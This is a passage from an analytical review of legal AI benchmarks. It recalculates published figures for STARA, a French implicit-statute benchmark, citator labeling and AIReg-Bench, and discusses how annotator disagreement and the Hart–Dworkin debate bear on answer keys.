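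*Benchmarking Legal RAG* also mislabels the row for earlier models as the best system from the 2025 study, but the figures match that study's average. The most accurate combination that Hariri and Ho tested reached 72%, so STARA's lead over earlier systems was about 11 points rather than 17.

The commercial scores partly reflect how the researchers had to enter the questions. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters, so they cut most of the explanation that the other tools received. In one published example, STARA and Lexis had to say whether a state has specific rules on alcohol and illegal drugs, while Westlaw had to say whether a state considers employers other than the last one when a worker has committed gross misconduct. Unless this is a printing mistake, Westlaw could have answered its question correctly and still lost the point. Lexis gave unstable answers. When the researchers repeated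 24 questions for three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

### Checking STARA's false positives

STARA answered "yes" to 181 questions where the key had "no". The researchers checked each of these apparent false positives against the statute and judged that 135 were real provisions missing from the lawyers' survey. They attributed another 44 to faulty reasoning by STARA, and in the last two it had cited the wrong state's law.

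One question was whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. People owe these debts when they have received more food stamps than the rules allow. STARA answered "yes" for West Virginia and Michigan, neither of which was on the lawyers' list. A section of the West Virginia Code, *Food stamp overissuance intercept of unemployment benefits*, requires the state's commissioner to "deduct and withhold" such debts, so STARA was right about West Virginia. The Michigan section that STARA cited only lets the state share information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food stamp program, so the lawyers' "no" was correct.

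The largest group of omissions concerned waivers, which let people keep benefits that the state paid them by mistake. The survey listed financial hardship as California's only ground for a waiver, but the state's code also protects people who were not at fault, if making them repay would be unfair, and some people whose employer pressured them into the claim. Omissions varied by state. Nine of Michigan's 31 answers were wrong, while the researchers found no omissions for Arizona or Kentucky. The researchers suggest that the lawyers missed provisions that were unusually worded or placed in definitions and cross-references.

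The published counts allow a check on the corrected accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (false positives + misses) ÷ questions

The paper reports 69 misses, which are questions where the key had "yes" and STARA did not. With these and the 181 false positives, accuracy should have been 1 − (181 + 69)/1,647, or 84.8%, before the correction, and 93.0% after it removed 135 false positives. The paper reports 83% and 92%, so its counts and rates do not match exactly.

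The mismatch probably comes from the count of misses. With 69 misses, STARA's recall before the correction would have been about 0.89, not the published 0.87. With 91, the formulas reproduce all of STARA's published rates, before and after the correction, so the count of 69 may leave some misses out. The gain is about eight points with either count, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

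The correction also raised STARA's recall from 0.87 to 0.89, because STARA had already reported every provision added to the key. By contrast, the enlarged *CanLegalRAGBench* key, which drew on four systems' results, lowered recall for most of them.

### The date and the sources

Some of STARA's remaining errors come from gaps in the questions. State codes often keep old rules because they still govern old claims. One Michigan provision bases benefits on a worker's average weekly wage, but only for benefit years that began before October 2000. An Indiana provision uses the worker's highest-earning quarter, but only for claims filed before July 2012. STARA answered "yes" when asked whether each state used the method in its old provision. The researchers marked both answers as reasoning errors, though they acknowledged that the question did not specify whether expired rules count.

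STARA described Indiana's method as historical and gave the cut-off date, so it had not misread the provision, but it had no instruction about how to treat expired rules. Many of the 44 reasoning errors involve such rules. A lawyer would normally take a present-tense question to be about current law, which supports the answer key, but the instruction would have needed only one sentence.

Dates also matter when judging the lawyers' omissions. The 2021 edition of the survey describes the law as of January 1 of that year and leaves later changes to the next edition, so omitting a law passed that March is not a mistake. A reviewer who checks an old survey against today's code could blame the lawyers for missing a law that did not yet exist.

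A question also needs to specify which sources count. The Department's lawyers included some rules that appear only in regulations or agency interpretations, while STARA searched only statutes. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, for example, the rules that let unemployed people look only for part-time work are in regulations or policy documents, so STARA could not have found them. Answering that Utah has no such rule would still mislead an unemployed person there, but it is not evidence of poor legal reasoning.

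Other misses came from STARA's keyword filters, which removed provisions with unexpected wording before the language model could read them. Two questions, on part-time work and on coverage of small nonprofit organizations, produced 24 of the 69 reported misses. The systems in Hariri and Ho's test searched both statutes and regulations, which gave them more of the law that the answer key relies on but also more irrelevant text. This difference makes their scores harder to compare with STARA's.

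### How far to trust the correction

Some of the 135 upheld answers are less clear than West Virginia's. One question was whether a state ignores retirement payments that a person's work during the base period did not affect. The base period is usually a year of recent employment that the state uses to calculate benefits. The researchers decided that the lawyers had missed 16 states, including Colorado. Colorado's statute reduces benefits by the amount of any pension to which a base-period employer contributed, and the researchers inferred that it ignores other pensions.

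But someone might earn a full pension from a company and, years later, return there for a few months of part-time work that doesn't affect the pension. The Colorado text that the researchers quote would still reduce that person's benefits, so on that reading the lawyers' "no" was right. The lawyers appear to have missed the same point in 16 states, which may mean they were using a narrower definition. Changing all 16 answers back to "no" would lower STARA's corrected accuracy by only one point.

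Waivers raise a similar problem. *Overpayments and Waivers* (2023), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, explains that New York has no official waiver law, but other New York laws stop the state from collecting overpayments from workers who received the money in good faith and made no false statements. Whether New York "waives" repayment depends on whether the term covers any rule with that effect. Even an exact reading of a statute may not settle the answer, because two states with identical laws may interpret them quite differently, as the U.S. Department of Labor cautions in *Nonmonetary Eligibility*, a chapter on who qualifies for benefits.

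The review could not find provisions that both STARA and the lawyers had missed, because nobody rechecked the questions on which both answered "no". A rough estimate is possible by assuming that STARA was as likely to find a provision the lawyers had missed as one they had found:

missed by both = (found only by STARA × found only by the lawyers) ÷ found by both

STARA alone found 135 provisions. The published rates imply that the lawyers alone found about 91 and that both found about 585. If the two searches missed provisions independently, about 21 more escaped both. Counting these as errors would lower STARA's corrected accuracy from 92% to about 90%. The 91 include some rules from regulations, which raises the estimate of missed provisions. But a provision with unusual wording may escape both a lawyer and a keyword filter, which would lower the estimate. Surani and colleagues relied on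 a similar independence assumption in their earlier tests and acknowledged that it might fail, because human researchers use keyword filters too.

The corrected score also cannot be compared with the commercial tools' scores. The researchers fully reviewed only STARA's false positives, partly because Westlaw had 596 of them. They checked all the tools on three questions and found that seven of STARA's nine apparent false positives were correct, as were three of Lexis's eight and five of Westlaw's 47. Westlaw and Lexis received no credit for these correct answers in the overall scores.

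The 135 changed answers make up 8.2% of the test. Westlaw's accuracy under the corrected key would be about 66% if it had answered "yes" to all of them and about 50% if it had answered "no". The range for Lexis is about 56% to 68%. STARA would still lead by at least 24 points, but this calculation uses only the omissions that STARA found. Westlaw or Lexis may have found others that would count against STARA. On another question, about how states calculate weekly benefits, the researchers upheld six of Westlaw's 21 apparent false positives and two of Lexis's five.

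The reviewers also had an interest in the result. Some of them had helped build STARA, and Daniel Ho co-wrote the papers that introduced the benchmark, the tool and the 2026 test. Their review could only help STARA's score. Their earlier tests had the same bias, because when STARA missed an item on a human list, its developers re-examined the item and removed it if they judged it irrelevant, which could only raise recall. In the TREC Legal Track, competing teams could appeal labels that favored a rival, but LaborBench had no such procedure.

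STARA cites the provisions it relies on, so outsiders can check individual answers themselves, for example by confirming that West Virginia's statute exists. Repeating the whole test is harder because outside researchers have to ask for access to the tool, which is in closed beta according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### What a fair re-check would require

Before seeing any tool's answers, reviewers would need to settle the date, the permitted sources and the definition of each term. For the waiver question, they would have to decide whether a rule like New York's counts. They should also ask the Department's lawyers about apparent omissions, since the lawyers may have used a narrower definition or relied on an agency's interpretation.

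The review would also have to include the roughly 1,400 questions on which STARA and the lawyers agreed. Reviewers could start with a random sample. If they checked 300 and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate in the whole group was below 1%, or about 14 questions. The sample should include "yes" answers, because the lawyers may have listed a rule that a state had already repealed, and STARA may have made the same mistake.

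At least two lawyers from outside the Stanford lab should judge each answer without knowing whether it came from the Department or from an AI tool. They should report their Cohen's kappa. If they still disagree after discussing a question, they could mark it as disputed instead of forcing it into a "yes" or "no".

The researchers could then rescore all three tools under the same key. They could reuse the existing answers from STARA and Lexis, but would need to rerun Westlaw wherever its shortened prompt changed the question.

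## Unnamed statutes in French judgments: where trained lawyers disagree

A court can apply an article of the French Civil Code without citing it. Article 2274, for example, provides that good faith is always presumed and that anyone who alleges bad faith must prove it. In one judgment, a court wrote that growing rent arrears did not by themselves establish a debtor's bad faith. The court was applying the presumption, but a search for "article 2274" would not find the passage.

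Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, built a benchmark for detecting when a French court applies a statute without naming it. Each of its 1,015 items pairs a short passage from a judgment with an article, and the system decides whether the court is applying that article's rule. A passage can share an article's wording without applying its rule. In one pair, the passage repeats article 606 on major repairs almost word for word, but the court is only quoting a lease that copied the article. Two trained lawyers labeled every pair and disagreed on a third of them. The published results show whether AI systems err on the same pairs.

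### How the pairs were chosen

1. The researchers collected 182,155 decisions of first-instance civil courts and cut the reasoning into passages of one or two sentences.
2. They trained a search model on 89,817 passages that did cite an article. They masked the citations so that the model had to match passages to articles by their content.
3. They ran this model on decisions it had not seen, skipping passages with words such as "article" or "code". For each remaining passage they took up to five of the closest articles, and dropped any that the decision cited elsewhere. This left 40,566 pairs.
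4. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, judged these pairs under instructions to answer "no" if in doubt. It accepted 4,206.
5. A legally trained member of the team chose 1,015 of the accepted pairs, covering 418 articles.

Because of step 4, every "no" in the final answer key is a pair that o3 got wrong. The benchmark is therefore harder than a random sample, especially for models that reason like o3.

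The filter may also have removed real applications. To check, the lawyers labeled 100 of the pairs that o3 had rejected, each with a different article. One lawyer answered "no" to all of them and the other to 98, and a third lawyer settled the two they disagreed on as "no". The rate of real applications among rejected pairs is therefore probably below 3%. But o3 rejected about 36,400 pairs, so a 3% rate would mean almost 1,100 missed applications. If 44% of all the accepted pairs are real, as in the benchmark, o3 found about 1,900 real applications. At the 3% rate, the filter would have removed more than a third of all real applications.

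The lawyers agreed on 98% of the rejected pairs in the control sample but on only 67% of the accepted pairs. Weighting these rates by the size of each group suggests that they would have agreed on about 95% of all 40,566 pairs.

The benchmark's precision and F1 scores do not carry over to unfiltered judgments, where real applications are much rarer. They may not carry over to other areas of law either, since 77% of the pairs come from the book of the Code that covers contracts, inheritance and matrimonial property.

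### Calculating the lawyers' agreement

The two lawyers, here called A and B, gave these labels:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 425 | 83 | 508 |
| A: no | 256 | 251 | 507 |
| Total | 681 | 334 | 1,015 |

They agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, or 66.6%. A answered "yes" to 50.0% of the pairs and B to 67.1%, so the agreement expected by chance is:

P(E) = 0.500 × 0.671 + 0.500 × 0.329 = 0.50

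Cohen's kappa is then:

κ = (0.666 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.33

This is low for legal data. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) cites a review of 29 publications on legal datasets in which the average Cohen's kappa was 0.76. But the comparison is harsh, because o3 had already removed most of the easy "no" pairs.

B's greater readiness to answer "yes" explains about half of the disagreement. A and B disagreed on 339 pairs. B accepted 173 more pairs than A, so they would have disagreed on 173 even if B had accepted every pair that A did. The other 166 disagreements are split evenly between pairs that only A accepted and pairs that only B accepted, so a difference in strictness cannot explain them.

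### A stricter third lawyer

A third lawyer settled the 339 disputed pairs and answered "no" to 314 of them (92.6%). In 147 cases, the lawyer reasoned that the passage only stated facts or a party's claims, and in another 61, that a special set of rules applied instead of the article.

Some disagreements look like mistakes. One passage reports a litigant's argument, which closely follows article 2251, that nobody can presume she gave up a time-limit defense. Annotator A marked the article as applied, although the passage begins by reporting what the litigant contests.

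Other disagreements concern the law itself. Article 1361 allows a "beginning of proof in writing" to replace a full written document if other evidence supports it. In a consumer credit case, a court described a copy of the contract as only a beginning of proof in writing. B concluded that the court was applying article 1361. A answered "no" because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof, and the adjudicator agreed with A.

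Floro and colleagues report that the adjudicator sided with A in 73.5% of the disputes, and suggest that A read the task more restrictively than B. But their totals imply that the adjudicator rejected 240 of the 256 pairs only B had accepted and 74 of the 83 only A had accepted. The adjudicator was therefore stricter than both A and B on the disputed pairs, and sided with A mainly because A had usually answered "no".

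The adjudicator did not rule on the 676 pairs where A and B agreed. The answer key therefore mixes two standards, and nobody knows how many of its 425 undisputed "yes" labels the adjudicator would have accepted.

### Where the models made mistakes

The researchers trained nine classifiers on part of the labeled data and tested them on the rest, rotating the parts so that every pair was used for testing. An ensemble of four of the underlying language models did best, with an F1 of 0.70. Of its 66 false positives, 45 (68%) were on disputed pairs.

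The ensemble wrongly answered "yes" to 14.3% of the disputed pairs where the key has "no" and 8.4% of the undisputed ones. Disputed pairs account for 68% of its false positives, compared with 56% of all pairs where the key has "no", the only pairs on which a false positive can occur. Comparing the 68% with the disputed share of the whole benchmark, which is only a third, would overstate the concentration.

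All nine classifiers and the ensemble had higher false-positive rates on disputed pairs, although for two of the nine the difference could be due to chance. The ten results are not independent, because all the systems learned from the same labels and the ensemble includes four of the language models.

The published counts are enough to calculate the ensemble's other scores for each group:

| | Agreed pairs | Disputed pairs | All pairs |
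|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 676 | 339 | 1,015 |
| Share with "yes" in the key | 63% | 7% | 44% |
| False positives | 21 of 251 (8.4%) | 45 of 314 (14.3%) | 66 of 565 (11.7%) |
| Missed applications | 161 of 425 (38%) | 11 of 25 (44%) | 172 of 450 (38%) |
| Accuracy | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Kappa between ensemble and key | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The paper's title, *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, fits the false positives but not the errors as a whole. The ensemble made 182 of its 238 errors on pairs where the lawyers agreed, mostly by missing real applications. It still did worse on disputed pairs when measured by kappa, which allows for the imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers. Its accuracy was higher on those pairs only because the answer in the key is "no" for nearly all of them, and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 93%.

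The choice of lawyer also affected which model scored best. Floro and colleagues tested ten language models without training them on the benchmark, and scored them against the final key and each lawyer's labels. Qwen-2.5-32B had the highest F1 on the final key (0.66) but came eighth on B's labels. Gemma-2-27B came first on B's labels with 0.81, but it answered "yes" to 94% of the pairs, and always answering "yes" would have scored 0.80. Qwen-2.5-32B led on both sets of labels when scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for a system no better than chance. Changing the lawyer can therefore change the ranking when the lawyers differ in strictness and the measure rewards frequent "yes" answers.

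These models all had at most 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and are well behind today's best, so the results don't show how often a leading model would make the same mistakes.

### Ranking the pairs instead

Floro and colleagues also used the models to rank the pairs instead of labeling them "yes" or "no". Their method, which needs no labeled examples, combines the votes of four language models, gives extra points when the models agree, and adds scores for textual similarity. Of the 200 highest-ranked pairs, 151 were correct according to the key, a precision of 76%, compared with 44% for a random selection. The list contained 34% of all the real applications.

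Of the 49 false positives in the top 200, 29 (59%) were disputed pairs. This is close to the 56% expected by chance, so the concentration of disputed pairs among false positives had almost disappeared. At least one of A and B had accepted 180 of the 200 pairs, which matters to a lawyer who wants a list of passages worth reading.

The 76% does not predict how well a search tool would work in practice. The method ranked the pairs for all articles in one list, but a lawyer would usually want examples for one article. The benchmark also has an average of 2.4 pairs per article, all already accepted by o3, whereas a real search would have to sort through hundreds of thousands of unfiltered passages.

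### Uncertain law or a strict adjudicator

Floro and colleagues suggest that lawyers and models may struggle with the same borderline cases. They cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that legal concepts have a core of settled meaning surrounded by cases where it is unclear whether they apply. In an unclear case, a court has to examine the facts closely, so the sentence that applies the rule can read like a statement of fact. The higher false-positive rate remained after the researchers controlled for the texts' length and shared words.

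Research outside law also supports this explanation. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students and 13 language models label texts from 14 political science studies. They used two of the students to decide whether a text was ambiguous and compared the models with the third, rotating the roles. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models agreed with the third student on 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. The study had no adjudicator, so strict adjudication cannot explain this drop.

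In the French data, however, many of the errors may be due to the adjudicator. For each of the 45 disputed false positives, one of the trained lawyers, A or B, had also answered "yes". A more lenient adjudicator would have counted some of these answers as correct. The ensemble's overall score might not have improved, because its existing answers would have an F1 of only 0.58 if the answer key were "yes" for every disputed pair. But the ensemble was trained on the strict adjudicator's labels, so a fair test would require retraining it.

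The lawyers could also open the whole judgment, while the models saw only the passage and the article. Some disputed pairs may be hard for models simply because the models couldn't see the surrounding text that shows who is speaking or which rules apply.

The published results fit all of these explanations. To separate them, the adjudicator and several new lawyers could label all 1,015 pairs without seeing the earlier labels. If the adjudicator rejected many of the 425 pairs that A and B had both accepted, the adjudicator would be stricter than they were. If the new lawyers split over the same pairs as A and B, the uncertainty would extend beyond the original lawyers. Researchers could then train and test the models on each lawyer's labels. If false positives still concentrated on the disputed pairs in every case, one strict adjudicator could not be the cause. Giving the models the full judgments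 would test whether missing context matters.

Clearer instructions would show whether the disagreement comes from the question or from the law. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the coding rules for one study, the students' chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The French lawyers' published instructions contain only the question of whether the article is implicitly applied and a list of possible answers. A rule that a party's argument never counts would settle the pair about the time limit, but not the one about consumer credit.

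Better instructions do not always resolve disagreement. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) classifies the arguments in Czech court decisions. For three of the eight types of argument, repeated revisions of the guidelines raised agreement only modestly. The researchers found few clear mistakes and concluded that the disagreement came mainly from the legal concepts.

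Annotators can also find their own mistakes on a second look. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 items for whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation, and found errors in 188 items. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the labels that annotators had withdrawn, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, since removing rejected labels removes disagreements, but disagreement among the remaining labels is better evidence of a real difference of opinion.

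### Sources of disagreement in human rights cases

An earlier study, *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), tried to sort legal disagreements by their source. Two experts read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They predicted the outcome for each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that an applicant said a state had violated, and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across the 76 combinations of case and article, the experts' agreement on which words to highlight had an average kappa of 0.24.

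The researchers listed possible sources of disagreement, including uncertain law, unclear accounts of the facts, missing information about the applicant's complaint, and the annotators' own views. They chose a measurable sign of each, such as a split vote among the judges for uncertain law. Missing information had the clearest effect. The court's database often leaves out an applicant's secondary complaints, and average kappa was 0.09 for these and 0.28 for the rest. Agreement was also lower for Article 6, on fair trials, because it has many parts and the experts were not told which one was at issue.

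The signs of uncertain law did not have the expected effect. Average kappa was higher when the judges had split (0.34) than when they were unanimous (0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled after those votes, but the cases dated from 2019 to 2022, which left little time for it to settle. A split vote may also be a poor sign of disagreement over which facts matter, since judges can reach different conclusions from the same facts.

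With only two experts and 76 combinations, the study cannot rule out legal uncertainty as a cause of disagreement, but it shows that an incomplete question can cause disagreement that looks like a dispute about the law. In the French benchmark, 43% of the disputes involved passages that the adjudicator said contained only facts or party claims. Until someone tests a clearer definition of "applied", these disputes are weak evidence that the law is uncertain.

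### Reporting agreed and disputed items separately

Benchmark builders should report scores separately for agreed and disputed items, as Floro and colleagues recommend. A single F1 of 0.70 does not show the ensemble's weak performance on disputed pairs or its many misses on agreed ones. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), an AI labeling method for privacy policies matched human labels on 81.3% of the segments where three annotators had agreed, but on only 57.7% of the disputed ones. Someone choosing a tool could use separate scores like these to decide which of its answers need a lawyer's review.

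Accuracy alone is not enough for this comparison, because it made the French ensemble look better on the disputed pairs. Reports should also give the number of items in each group, the share with each answer, and the rates of both kinds of error. If builders publish every annotator's labels, as Koref and colleagues did, others can recalculate the scores under a different rule, such as one that accepts several answers.

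Two annotators will not find all the disputed pairs. If lawyers are evenly divided on a pair, any two of them will agree about half the time. The 676 "agreed" French pairs may therefore include many that another two lawyers would disagree on. More annotators would find more of these pairs but would cost more.

Language models might help to find texts on which trained lawyers disagree. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the 13 models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the students as on texts that did not. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked three law-trained annotators and ten recent models about the legal philosophy behind 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators disagreed. However, the question had only three possible answers, so whenever all three annotators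 differed, one of them had also chosen "hard to say". The models may therefore have chosen it because an opinion did not address the question, rather than because lawyers would dispute the answer.

A single model's confidence is a less reliable guide. Where the French ensemble gave a pair a score between 0.8 and 0.9, the key had "yes" for 98% of the agreed pairs but only 38% of the disputed ones. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) found that the confidence of models predicting the outcomes of European human rights cases only partly matched how the judges' votes had split. Models can help identify which items need more annotators, but a benchmark builder should also send a random sample of the remaining items to extra lawyers to estimate how many disputes the models missed.

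## Precedent treatment and AI Act compliance: scoring when more than one answer is defensible

Floro and colleagues asked a third lawyer to choose the label when their two French lawyers disagreed. That makes sense if every disputed question has a right answer that an experienced lawyer is likely to find. But some legal questions may have no right answer until a court chooses one, and for those the label only records the third lawyer's choice. Legal philosophers disagree about whether such questions exist. Three recent projects avoid requiring a single correct label by accepting several labels, asking experts for probabilities, or having lawyers compare answers in pairs.

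### Whether hard cases have right answers

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argues that general words need a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate rules. Around this core there will always be a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where whoever applies the rule has to make a decision "which is not dictated to him". Deduction cannot settle whether the toy car is forbidden, because the open question is whether it falls under the rule.

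Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases have right answers, and defended this view against its critics in *No Right Answer?* (1978). Oxford Law Blogs' *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) explains that part of his defense is logical, since a legal proposition that must be either true or false necessarily has one right answer. One of the two answers is always right if "the toy car is not a vehicle under this rule" is true whenever "the toy car is a vehicle under this rule" is not. But if the negative statement needs legal support of its own, both statements may lack support, and the question has no answer yet.

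Logic alone doesn't settle which answer is right, so Dworkin's judge looks for the interpretation that best justifies the community's law as a whole. In the park example, the judge might ask whether the ban is there for safety or for quiet, and how the town's other rules treat children's play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* describes the wider theory as an account of what ultimately gives people their legal rights and obligations. For Dworkin, an answer can be right even if some competent lawyers could never be persuaded of it, so disagreement among experts doesn't refute the theory.

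On Hart's view, an answer key for penumbral questions records people's choices, so a system's score on those questions measures its agreement with them. Some choices can still be better than others, because Hart accepted that a decision can be rational without following logically from the rule. A benchmark could therefore reject a badly reasoned answer, but it would have to grade the reasoning as well as the label.

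On Dworkin's view, a single answer key is legitimate in principle, but a benchmark builder may have the wrong one. Three annotators can outvote two who have found the better interpretation. So neither philosopher gives a builder grounds for treating a majority of experts as correct by definition.

Restricting a benchmark to settled questions is also harder than it looks. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, denied that a rule's wording could settle any case by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that a rule against vehicles in the park was meant to keep out a monument. A benchmark builder who identified easy questions only by their clear wording would include this one.

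Nagl (2026) explains in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* that under German examination law, examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently, with weighty reasons. A defensible solution with weak arguments may still earn fewer points than a stronger one. Graders can apply this rule without settling the philosophical dispute over whether a legal question has a single right answer, but they must read the candidate's reasons.

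### Several acceptable labels for a precedent

Lawyers who rely on an old decision need to know how later courts have treated it. A later court may overrule the decision, criticize it, or distinguish it, which means finding that it doesn't apply because the facts are different. Commercial services called citators label these treatments, but they often label the same one differently. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether language models could do the labeling.

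Demir and Canbaz took their answer key from a 2018 study in which Paul Hellyer checked the labels of three commercial citators. They changed it in two ways to allow for disagreement. They dropped the citations that Hellyer had marked as ambiguous, meaning that reasonable experts might disagree about the treatment. Where Hellyer had accepted several labels for a citation, such as both "criticized" and "questioned", a model needed to name only one of them. But if Hellyer had explicitly corrected a citator's label, only the corrected label counted. The final dataset has 239 citations, 46 of which have more than one acceptable detailed label.

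Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, scored highest when the labels were grouped into five broad categories, with 79.1% correct. GPT-5-mini scored highest with the detailed labels, at 67.7%. "Limited or distinguished" is an acceptable category for 156 of the 239 citations, so a program that always gave that answer would score 65%, only 14 points below Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the five-category test, the key lists 261 acceptable categories for 239 citations, so at most 22 citations have more than one, which limits how much accepting several labels can have raised the score. If Gemini had needed this leniency for all 22, a strict key would have given it 69.9%. The extra labels lower the paper's recall figures, because a model could name only one category per citation and every other acceptable category counts as a miss. Even a perfect model could not have exceeded 92% recall, so Gemini's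 72% understates its performance.

The main drawback of leniency is lost information. A model that names one of two acceptable labels gets full credit even if it could not have recognized the other, and a lawyer would want to know that a court both criticized a decision and refused to follow it. A lenient key can still be too strict. In one case, a court complained that the rule in an earlier decision, *In re Matthews*, produced "unintended and inequitable results", and declined to follow it. The model answered "criticized or questioned", but the key accepted only "limited or distinguished". Demir and Canbaz count this as an error but call the model's answer highly defensible.

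Mistaking an overruled case for one that a court merely mentioned could ruin an argument, while confusing "criticized" with "questioned" may not matter. Demir and Canbaz therefore placed the five categories on a severity scale, from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated decision, and measured how far each answer was from the key. On the detailed labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller average error than GPT-5-mini (0.38 versus 0.43), although GPT-5-mini was right more often.

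This measure has its own weakness. It gives partial credit for near misses, and "limited or distinguished" is in the middle of the scale, so it can reward a system for avoiding extreme answers. One of those extremes is "invalidated", the answer a lawyer most needs to catch. The published label counts imply that a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have an average error between 0.42 and 0.51. In the five-category test, Gemini 2.5 Flash's lowest average error was 0.39, and no other model's was below 0.51.

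### Probabilities of compliance with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. Many of its terms are general, and no court had interpreted them when Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) built *AIReg-Bench*. The benchmark records how people with legal training read the Act in September 2025.

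OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems across eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the Act. The researchers instructed the model to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to build violations into the rest. Six raters, who were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, then scored the probability that the system complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Three of them rated each excerpt.

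Marino and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Unlike Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, alpha works for any number of them, and it can take into account how far apart their ratings are:

α = 1 − D(o) ÷ D(e)

D(o) is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. D(e) is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than expected by chance.

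A common way to measure disagreement on a numerical scale is to square the difference between two ratings. The raters disagreed most about a credit-scoring system's risk management, which they rated 1, 5 and 5. The three pairs of ratings have squared differences of 16, 16 and 0, an average of 10.7. For ratings of 4, 5 and 5, the average would have been only 0.7. For two ratings drawn at random from all 360 published ratings, the average squared difference is about 4.36.

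Alpha for the whole benchmark was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions. If they used squared differences to calculate alpha, two ratings of the same excerpt had an average squared difference of about 1.5, so the raters typically differed by a little more than one point.

Part of the disagreement arose because some raters were stricter than others. One tended to score almost a point lower than the rest, and another 0.6 points higher. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. The researchers kept both raters' scores to avoid choosing raters after seeing the results. The increase doesn't show whether the two were careless or held a consistent but unusual view of what the Act requires.

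Ten language models rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's rating with the median of the three human ratings. The table shows six of the models. Weighted kappa penalizes large differences more than small ones, and a positive bias means a model's ratings were too favorable to the system.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average error (points) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
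| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. GPT-4o ranked the excerpts about as well as GPT-5, with rank correlations of 0.842 and 0.838, but rated them almost half a point too high. The high ratings might not matter to a regulator deciding which companies to inspect first, but they could falsely reassure a company checking whether its own system complies.

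Gemini's higher score (0.863, against 0.651 for the raters) does not show that it judges compliance better than they do, because the two scores are different statistics and are based on different comparisons. The median of three ratings smooths out individual oddities, so anyone's ratings will tend to match it more closely than they match a single person's. Nagl found the same mismatch in several studies of automatic graders for legal answers. A fairer test would compare each human rater and each model with the median of the other raters.

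The median also hides minority ratings. The excerpt with ratings of 1, 5 and 5 has a median of 5, so a model that answers 1 has an error of four points even though one of the three experts gave the same rating. The scale is ambiguous too. A rating of 3 might come from someone who thinks the excerpt is missing information, or from someone who knows every fact but finds the article unclear. Raters could flag an excerpt as difficult, which might have helped to separate such cases, but they rarely did.

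Synthetic documents may also make the task easier than real compliance work, because GPT-4.1 mini planned each violation before it wrote the excerpt. Real companies don't write their documentation around a planned violation. The benchmark doesn't test whether an AI agent would itself obey the Act.

### Comparing legal work in pairs

A memo or contract clause has no single label to check against. Graders can score it with a rubric, which assigns points to each criterion, or compare two answers and choose the better one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practicing lawyers use both methods on the same 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor. The tasks and rubrics came from Harvey, a legal AI company.

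The researchers needed a measure of quality that did not depend on either method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to each task by varying qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. Each lawyer judged one answer at each level, either by scoring all three or by comparing them in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
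|---|---|---|
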